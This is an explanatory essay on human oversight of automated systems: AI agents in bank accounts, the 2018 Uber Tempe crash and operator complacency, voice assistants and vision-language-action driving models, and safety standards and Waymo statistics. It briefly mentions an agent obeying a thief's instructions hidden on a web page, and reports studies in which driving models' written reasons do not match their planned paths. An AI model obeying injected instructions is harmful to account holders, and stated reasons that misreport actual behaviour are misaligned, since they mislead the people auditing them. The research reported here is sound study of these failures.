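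Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said that its existing regime gives it "enough regulatory bite" without new rules for AI, according to City AM's *AI could trigger a PPI level scandal in 'two weeks'*. Existing rules have the advantage of covering a false statement about a fee whether it comes from a chatbot, a leaflet or an employee, and they don't go out of date when the technology changes. The OCC similarly tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

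Parliament's Treasury Committee has criticised institutions for "not doing enough to manage the risks presented by AI". Zango, a compliance firm, interviewed 27 senior leaders from companies including Lloyds, Santander and Monzo, and spoke to 60 other practitioners. They complained that Britain lacked practical guidance of the kind published in the United States. One unnamed compliance chief said that a scandal like the £38 billion one over payment protection insurance (PPI), in which British banks sold unsuitable policies to millions of people over two decades, "could happen in two weeks with AI".

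Zango stands to gain from alarm about compliance, and two weeks is one person's guess. But the mechanism is plausible, because a chatbot can give the same bad advice to every customer who asks, while a bad habit takes time to spread among thousands of salespeople. Chatbot conversations also leave transcripts, which most sales conversations in branches did not. A bank that kept and read the transcripts could find and compensate the affected customers far sooner than banks did over PPI.

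### When the customer's own agent makes the mistake

The bank chose the chatbot in the overdraft case, but customers have also begun to give other companies' AI agents access to their accounts, to pay bills or shop for them. In the autumn of 2026 American banks started warning customers that they might have to pay for the agents' mistakes. JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America did so after tightening their rules on outside access to accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). In November Ally Bank told customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions or take unintended actions and cause significant losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

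Banks set different terms for AI agents that act in customers' accounts. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports that Wells Fargo, from 24 November, treats a transaction by an authorised agent as if the customer had made it. PNC forbids outside agents from making transactions unless it has specifically permitted them. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi holds customers responsible for what third-party agents do in their accounts, but that customers who use Citi's own AI tools take on no extra liability.

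Banks have a reasonable argument against covering every loss from an agent's mistake, because they would be insuring other companies' software. If a customer tells an agent to pay a $120 electricity bill and it pays $1,200, the bank sees only a valid instruction from inside the account. The bank did not choose the agent, can't test it and doesn't know what the customer asked for.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). This would benefit customers, but banks would lose a cheap source of funds. Customers are also badly placed to judge an agent's error rate. The company that built the agent could measure and reduce that rate, but it is not a party to the agreement between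 the customer and the bank.

A bank's terms don't settle who pays. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, much depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, and the law behind the rule limits how far a contract can waive a consumer's protections. Crowell & Moring write that giving an agent access doesn't decide the matter alone, because it also depends on the customer's instructions, the method of access, the company operating the agent and the circumstances of the transfer. The $1,200 payment is a hard case because the customer authorised a payment to that company, but not that amount. A customer whose agent obeyed a thief's instructions hidden on a web page would seem to have a stronger claim, but the banks' new terms could treat both payments as the customer's own.

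Some companies are limiting the possible loss instead. Google's Gemini can now analyse a user's spending through a "read only" feature, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, TechRadar reports. A read-only agent can still give bad advice, but it can't send $1,200 by mistake. Bank of America is restricting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable, and believes a person should approve any money leaving an account, according to Albu. That approval would probably catch a bill ten times too large, but it would be less reliable at catching a payment of the usual amount to the wrong account, especially if the customer approves a dozen payments a week with a tap on a phone.

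## The Uber test car crash in Tempe, 2018

A person monitoring a self-driving car may have two seconds to act, while a customer approving an AI agent's payment can take a minute. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. She had been looking down and raised her eyes about a second before the impact.

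The car used no language model, but Uber relied on a person to catch the software's errors, as hospitals and banks do. The record of how that failed is unusually detailed. The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and then predicted where each object would go. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Uber gave the NTSB the car's data, which cover the crash at intervals of a fraction of a second.

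### The last six seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the central strip of a wide road, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was in the right-hand lane at 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Its sensors first detected her when she was about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
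| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object and the positions where it had already detected the object. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would probably continue along it. But each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The positions the sensors had detected showed her walking steadily across the road, yet the software kept predicting that she would stand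 still or travel alongside the car.

Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough. Uber's engineers had not designed the software for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it gave such pedestrians no goal. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers on test drives. But the company had not designed its software to account for them.

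### A pause to avoid false alarms

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to check whether the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when this pause began.

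Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Banks face the same trade-off when they set a threshold. Uber's worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking.

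The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently. Vasquez grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The pause probably mattered less than what the software did in the seconds before it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had braked as hard as its limits allowed the moment it recognised the emergency, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive. The software needed to predict her path sooner to avoid hitting her.

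### The brakes Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo XC90, which comes with a system that warns drivers of collisions and brakes automatically. Uber set this system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later, but Volvo's system would have braked immediately and harder. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an obvious interest in the result.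 However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Switching off the Volvo system removed a backup for the operator as well as for the software. Suppose an operator misses one such hazard in ten, and Volvo's system fails to prevent a collision in three cases out of 20, as in the simulation. If their failures are unrelated, both would fail in 1.5% of cases, compared with 10% for the operator alone.

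### One operator instead of two

Uber's test cars used to carry two employees. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other sat beside them and noted anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. The change let the company run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

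The second employee might have seen Herzberg. Their presence would also have reminded the operator to watch the road and made it awkward to watch anything else. Removing the second employee gave the operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber had a reason for each of these decisions, but each relied on the operator to compensate. By March 2018 she was the only safeguard against the software's errors. She was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake for the whole drive, although she usually didn't have to steer or brake.

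Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. Records from the streaming service show that on the night of the crash her account was playing a television show from 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, until after the crash at 9:58. Video from the car shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before impact, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds.

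Her lawyers said instead that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023). She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. In all of these accounts, she wasn't watching the road.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. The NTSB estimates she would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead under working street lights. Full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time.

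Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had taken that long again, even an alert at the start of the pause would have come too late. Uber needed an operator who was already watching the road, and its software did not alert her until a fifth of a second before the crash.

### Complacency and the cameras nobody checked

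The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is monitoring an automated system less carefully than one should, usually because it rarely fails. It cites decades of research, in settings from air traffic control to the grounding of a passenger ship, and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems. People who monitor these systems, like reviewers of AI output, also catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare.

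Experience on the route could only have encouraged her. Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Even if one trip in 50 had led to an emergency like this one, an operator would have had a 23% chance of completing 73 trips without one. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement, "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem."

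Complacency isn't a full explanation, though. It's hard to keep attention from drifting after half an hour of uneventful driving, but Vasquez chose to start a television show before leaving for the road. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* reports that Uber banned phone use at the wheel and that Vasquez drove past a poster warning against it on the way out of the garage.

But Uber had good reason to expect that operators would break the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It found them by reviewing video from cameras facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched this video unless somebody had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

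Regular checks would have taken little time. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Watching ten minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken each supervisor less than three hours. If Vasquez often looked down as much as she did that night, ten minutes would have been enough to reveal it.

The NTSB traces this lack of supervision to the company's safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how an organisation handles risk. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in safety management. The unit had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the failures of the software and the operator "symptoms of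 a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

### Who answered for the death

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with its operators' complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Tests found a level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood that could have impaired her judgment.

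Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons and returned the case to Maricopa for possible charges against others. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

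In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame when an automated system fails although they had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose instruments misled them in the 1979 accident, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who lost control of their aircraft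 in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

Elish also applies the idea to Tempe, though she wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation. Much of the idea fits the case. Days after the crash, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver, Vasquez. Television channels repeatedly showed footage of her looking down. Vasquez had not chosen the pause, the disabled brakes or the loss of the second operator, yet she was the only person prosecutors charged.

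The part about control fits less well. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road, working brakes and enough time to use them. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but she would have needed to respond within about two seconds, which drivers often do. Blaming her also did not protect the technology's reputation. The NTSB described the software's faults in detail, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests within eight days.

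There is strong evidence that the operator's inattention was decisive. The NTSB found no sign that she was tired or impaired, and she knew the rule. If she had been watching, Herzberg would probably have lived. But Herzberg would probably also have lived if Uber had left the Volvo system on, and Uber's own simulation suggests that better path prediction would have saved her too. Visual Expert, a site on human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by documenting how badly people monitor automation and then naming the monitor as the cause. A common failing can still be a cause, so the contradiction is not complete, but it is a poor reason to blame the operator alone. Another operator with a phone would have had the same software and the same disabled brakes, and Uber had already caught 18 such operators.

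### Where language models differ

The crash differs in some ways from errors in a hospital or bank. Uber's engineers could find that their software assigned no goal to jaywalkers and add one, whereas a language model has no such rule to correct. A doctor reading a draft note can also stop and think, which should make the doctor a better safeguard than a driver. But nobody could overlook the crash, while a wrong drug in a record may go unnoticed for years.

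The way Uber set up the operator's job applies more directly to language models. A hospital that adopts an AI scribe may reasonably rely on the doctor's review, then shorten appointments, then drop a clerk's second check, each time assuming the doctor will catch any remaining errors. It should consider the combined effect of these decisions, which Uber apparently did not do.

Hospital software can record how long a draft stayed open and how much the doctor changed, which gives hospitals an equivalent of Uber's unwatched camera footage. If a doctor hardly ever changes anything, the hospital could compare some of that doctor's notes with recordings of the appointments before a patient is harmed.

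### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with these changes:

- The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed.
- It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.
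- Volvo's warning and braking system stayed on. Uber changed its own radars' frequency to prevent interference, and worked with Volvo to settle which system had priority.
- Each car again carried two employees. A camera sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- A new safety department, separate from the development teams, took over operator training.

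Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. But it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result doesn't show that the pause had been unnecessary at 45 mph. In 2020 the company announced the sale of its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

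The NTSB wanted regulators to require such precautions from every developer. Federal guidance only invited companies to submit a safety report, and no official assessed the reports. By November 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Arizona had banned Uber but had not changed its rules, so another company could still test there with one operator, as Uber had done.

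## Language models in cars

Since the Tempe crash, carmakers have begun to use language models in voice assistants, in the systems that steer and brake, and in the tools engineers use to write a car's software. The danger of a mistake depends on what the model controls and how long people have to notice it.

### A voice command that turned off the headlights

Older voice assistants match a driver's words to a fixed list of commands. A language model can also handle a request that isn't on the list, such as "I'm freezing". Volkswagen added ChatGPT to its assistant in 2024, and Tesla added Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in 2025. About 85% of new cars in China had a voice system in 2025, according to 黄 (2026) in *师傅停止下雨”登上热搜背后*, an article for the business outlet Yicai. That figure doesn't separate language models from older software.

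Most requests to a car's voice assistant are for music or directions, and a misunderstanding does no harm. But early on 25 February 2026, on a dark highway in China, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, told the car to turn off all the reading lights. The car turned off its headlights and hit a barrier seconds later. The driver was unhurt. According to 24 Chasa's *Бъг в гласова команда изключва светлините по време на движение*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, the driver had asked for the lights back, and the system had replied that the function was not available.

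Lynk & Co updated its software so that drivers can turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that owners of other electric cars then tried similar commands. Most cars refused a direct request to turn off the headlights, but some obeyed a vaguer request to turn off all the lights. The related brand Zeekr admitted this fault in some models and corrected it. Engineers had evidently foreseen the danger and blocked the obvious wording, but people can phrase a request in too many ways to block them all. Removing the assistant's control of the headlights is a better fix because it works whatever the driver says. A draft Chinese standard would go further and require physical controls for 19 functions, including lights, gears and wipers.

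None of these reports says that the assistant used a language model, and a badly built list of commands could fail in the same way, so calling this a language-model crash would be a guess. It is unclear whether a language model has caused any crash on a public road. To establish that one had, an investigator would need a record as detailed as the one Uber gave the NTSB.

### From camera images to a path

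The driving systems are a more direct use. A vision-language-action model is a language model that also takes in camera images and produces movements. The best-known family is Alpamayo, from the chip company NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an early version, describes how the model plans:

1. Software turns each camera image into 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes in place of words. It adds a record of the car's recent movement.
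2. The language model writes a short reason for what the car should do, such as yielding to a pedestrian.
3. A smaller network takes the images and the reason, starts from random numbers, and adjusts them in five steps into a plan. The plan has 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second, which give the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns.
4. Ordinary equations of motion turn those pairs into positions on the road. The speed at the next step, for instance, is the current speed plus the acceleration times 0.1 seconds. The car follows this path until a new plan replaces it.

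All this took 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, in which time a car going 44 mph, the speed of the Uber car, travels about six feet. Writing the reason took 70 of those milliseconds. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, tried a different design in its research model EMMA, which is built on Google's Gemini. The model writes everything as plain text, including the path, according to *EMMA* (2024). Using text for everything lets one model learn many tasks, but generating it is slow. When NVIDIA had its own model generate the path token by token, planning took 312 milliseconds, enough time for a car at the same speed to travel about 20 feet.

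General-purpose chatbots are far from being able to drive. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes how three researchers connected several of them to a rented Toyota Corolla and had them drive round a course of cones in a parking lot. The car moved in short lurches.

NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. It left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version trained to plan without writing reasons. It drove 0.5 km on average between events (leaving the road or coming too close to somebody), compared with 0.38 km for the other version. When NVIDIA excluded close encounters that were not the car's fault, the two versions did equally well. Writing reasons therefore seems to help somewhat in hard scenes, although an event every half kilometre would be alarming on an ordinary street.

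NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Carmakers use them to train smaller models that fit in a car. When NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in January 2026 that Alpamayo would feature in the Mercedes-Benz CLA (Chea, 2026, *First Nvidia AI-powered Mercedes self-driving car to hit roads in Q1*), this did not necessarily mean that customers' cars would run Alpamayo itself. The teacher that NVIDIA announced in June has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In October NVIDIA added Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion and is designed to run in the car ten times a second. Volvo is adopting the wider Alpamayo software, and the ride-hailing company Bolt plans at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia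 For European Self-Driving Push* reports that none of the European projects was yet a full commercial service.

### Written reasons and actual driving

NVIDIA presents the written reasons as a way to inspect and audit the car's decisions. That works only if the reasons correspond to the car's path. In NVIDIA's own training, when engineers rewarded the model only for good reasons, the average grade for the reasons rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but a score for agreement between reason and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When they rewarded agreement too, that score rose to 0.85. The score comes from the same simple matching rules that generated the reward, so it may overstate the agreement in a model trained on them.

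Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran an outside test in which they edited the reasons that models had written, left the images unchanged, and measured how far the path moved. They also checked whether a car whose reason mentioned going left or right ended up on that side. The table gives results for three models on the same recorded scenes. Each shift is a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of merely rewording the reason.

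| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Shift after changing the decision in the reason | Shift after deleting the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 19% | Under 1% |

For the two Alpamayo models, the side named in the reason predicted the side the path took no better than chance. The test may be a little unfair to them. Many of their reasons describe a "nudge", a brief move around an obstacle after which the car returns to its line, and Manalu and colleagues looked only at where the path ended. AutoVLA scored well, but it receives a driving instruction, so its reason and its path could agree because both follow the instruction. Removing the reason changed its path more than replacing it with one that gave a different decision, which suggests that the reason's content mattered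 little.

Other experiments also suggest that a driving model's written reasoning has little effect on the path it plans. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning text barely changed planning scores. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), researchers gave driving models reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene, and the models planned nearly identical paths. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a standard model reached an overall consistency of only 27.7%. A training method improved consistency but made the predicted paths about 5% less accurate.

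An engineer who samples the written reasons and finds them sensible therefore learns little about the driving. The same is true of an investigator who reads after a crash that the car was slowing for a stopped truck.

### Plans that run into a stopped car

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for NVIDIA, examined a dangerous version of this mismatch in Alpamayo-1.5. In a simulator, they placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and had the model produce six plans for each scene. In 58.1% of these plans, the car hit the obstacle.

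A simple statistical test on the model's internal image data could almost perfectly distinguish scenes with an obstacle from the same scenes without one, so the model had the information it needed. But the planned distance depended mostly on the car's recent speed. Removing the record of that speed changed the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In one comparison, the researchers turned a car stopped 8 metres ahead sideways across the lane. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 41 centimetres.

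A car makes a new plan many times a second, so a bad plan might not matter if the next one is better. To test this, the researchers let the model drive in a second simulator, behind a car that stopped. It had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 scenes. It slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the stopped car in 13 of them.

Cercola and colleagues then changed the step that generates the path to penalize any plan that went beyond a safe stopping point. Without retraining, the model hit nothing in the 24 scenes, so it could already brake properly, but the obstacle had originally had too little influence on its plans. The remedy is not ready for a car, because the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position. When the researchers estimated the position from the model's own image data, the share of plans that hit an obstacle at unfamiliar sites still fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. But the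 estimate did not work in the second simulator, and even after adjustment it was poor at telling a stopped car from a moving one.

Ordinary tests can miss this fault. Developers often score a model by comparing its plans with recordings of human driving, which seldom show a car heading towards a stationary object at speed. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object nearby, usually a car parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of the model's plans would have hit it. A developer who used only recordings could conclude that the model handles stopped cars fairly well.

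These experiments don't give a crash rate, because every hazard was simulated. The model also drove without the other software that carmakers add, which can override it. Alpamayo-1.5 is a teacher model, meant for training smaller ones, so a carmaker would have to repeat the tests on the smaller model it installs.

### What can overrule the model

In the Mercedes CLA, an AI system does the main driving, and conventionally engineered software, which NVIDIA calls a "parallel classical safety stack", runs beside it as a guardrail. Waymo's cars combine a fast network that merges camera, lidar and radar data with a slower vision-language model for unusual situations (*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*, Waymo, 2025). A separate system monitors every path the driving software proposes (Waymo, 2026).

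Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave the reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that rely on a single network, so it has an interest in saying this, but the stopped-car experiments support his claim.

A safety layer can be much simpler than the model it checks, because it can check a proposed path without analysing why the model chose it. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes hard. If the layer detects a stationary object 20 metres ahead on the proposed path, it has about a third of a second before it must brake.

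The layer must itself detect the object and correctly determine that it is standing still. If it relied on the driving model's image data, it might make the same errors in telling stopped cars from moving ones, whereas radar measures speed directly. Waymo's layer is an AI system, which may let it handle situations too complicated for fixed rules, but an AI checker trained on the same recordings as the driver could make the same mistakes. Both kinds of layer must also avoid braking unnecessarily, the problem that led Uber to delay its emergency braking.

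### Tolerances that engineers write down

Car engineers have to be more explicit than hospitals and banks, which often adopt a tool without stating how many errors they will accept. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a car's electronics, engineers must list what could go wrong with each function. They rate every hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Steering that locks at speed would normally be rated D, while engineers commonly rate the loss of both headlights B.

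The question about avoiding harm is effectively about a catch rate. A hazard gets a mild rating if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and the worst rating if fewer than 90% could. The doctors who edited AI-drafted messages caught at most 35% of the planted errors. On this scale their review would get the worst rating, as a car with no driver does, and the engineers would have to make the drafts as safe as they would need to be if nobody checked them.

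Level D of the standard limits random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, to less than one violation of a safety requirement per 100 million hours of operation. The standard sets no such rate for software, because a programming mistake isn't random and causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur. Instead, it requires methods such as reviews and tests that exercise each condition in the code.

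A language model fits neither case well. Nothing in Alpamayo had broken when it planned a path through a stopped car, and it has no line of code that an engineer could correct. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, when a system works as built but its design or sensors are inadequate. Uber's software, which assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, is an example. Manufacturers have to search for situations that trigger such hazards, including ones they haven't thought of, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI and adds requirements for areas such as training data and monitoring after release. It doesn't set a pass mark for neural networks, so each manufacturer still has to choose and defend its own.

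A benchmark percentage cannot replace a target for failures per hour. Suppose a model makes ten plans a second and 99.9% of them are safe. That would be an excellent test score, but the model would still make 36 unsafe plans in every hour of driving. If each unsafe plan caused a failure, the model would have to make fewer than three unsafe plans in every ten trillion to meet the level D hardware target. That limit is too strict, because the next plan usually replaces a bad one before it does any harm. But later plans may not correct the error if they share its cause, as in the simulated crashes, where the model kept planning too little braking.

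ISO 26262 offers one way round the problem by letting engineers divide a level D requirement between two parts of a system if the parts are independent enough. One part can then have no integrity level, provided the other meets level D alone. A carmaker could in principle let a language model propose paths and apply the full level D requirement to a simpler safety layer. The carmaker would then have to show that this layer catches every dangerous path, including those that can be recognised only by judging another driver's intentions.

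ISO 26262 also covers the tools that engineers use, which matters when a language model writes the car's code. Engineers assess whether a tool could introduce an error into the product and how likely they are to detect it. If detection is unlikely, they have to show that the tool is reliable before they depend on it. A language model would be hard to qualify this way, since it can give different answers to the same request. It is more practical to put its code through the same reviews and tests as a new engineer's code.

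Software engineers can check a model's work more easily than a doctor with a draft note can, because they can run the code. But their tests can miss errors if the same model writes them. If the model misreads a requirement in kilometres per hour as miles per hour, it may repeat the mistake in the test, and the test will pass.

### 275 million miles

For a complete car, the obvious benchmark is the human driver. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how much driving a fair comparison would take. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same rate, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be

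*e*^(−1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*)

To be 95% confident that the car is no worse, testers need to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance, assuming nobody dies. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

In 2016, driving with nobody at the wheel seemed close to impossible. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles that way, according to the company, and were adding over 4 million a week. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. These crash figures include every crash a Waymo car was in, whoever was to blame.

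Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give firmer evidence sooner. Waymo says the 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, but the difference is still far too large to be luck. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer in the update to the end of March, which works out to about three crashes instead of 48.

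Deaths alone can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, who would have had only about three in 270 million miles at the national rate. Waymo's cars have also been present at fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count that includes crashes regardless of fault is no longer zero.

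Waymo does these analyses itself, but this is less of a worry because it doesn't keep the data private. According to Quartz (2026), it reports its crashes to federal safety authorities, and the research behind the figures has been peer reviewed. Quartz also reports that analysts see a limit in the cars driving only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results don't carry over to a snowy country road.

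Waymo's results also provide little evidence about language models in particular, because they come from a whole system with lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate safety layer. The company has also kept changing the software as the miles accumulated. A carmaker that builds a camera-based car on a small model related to Alpamayo can't use Waymo's record as evidence for its own car.

It would have to build up its own, and how long the proof takes depends on the size of the fleet. If each of Bolt's planned 25,000 robotaxis drove 200 miles a day (an assumed figure), they would cover 275 million miles in 55 days. About three people would die in that time if the cars were as safe as human drivers, and about 30 if they were ten times as dangerous. With 100 cars, the company would put far fewer people at risk each day, but the same proof would take nearly 38 years.
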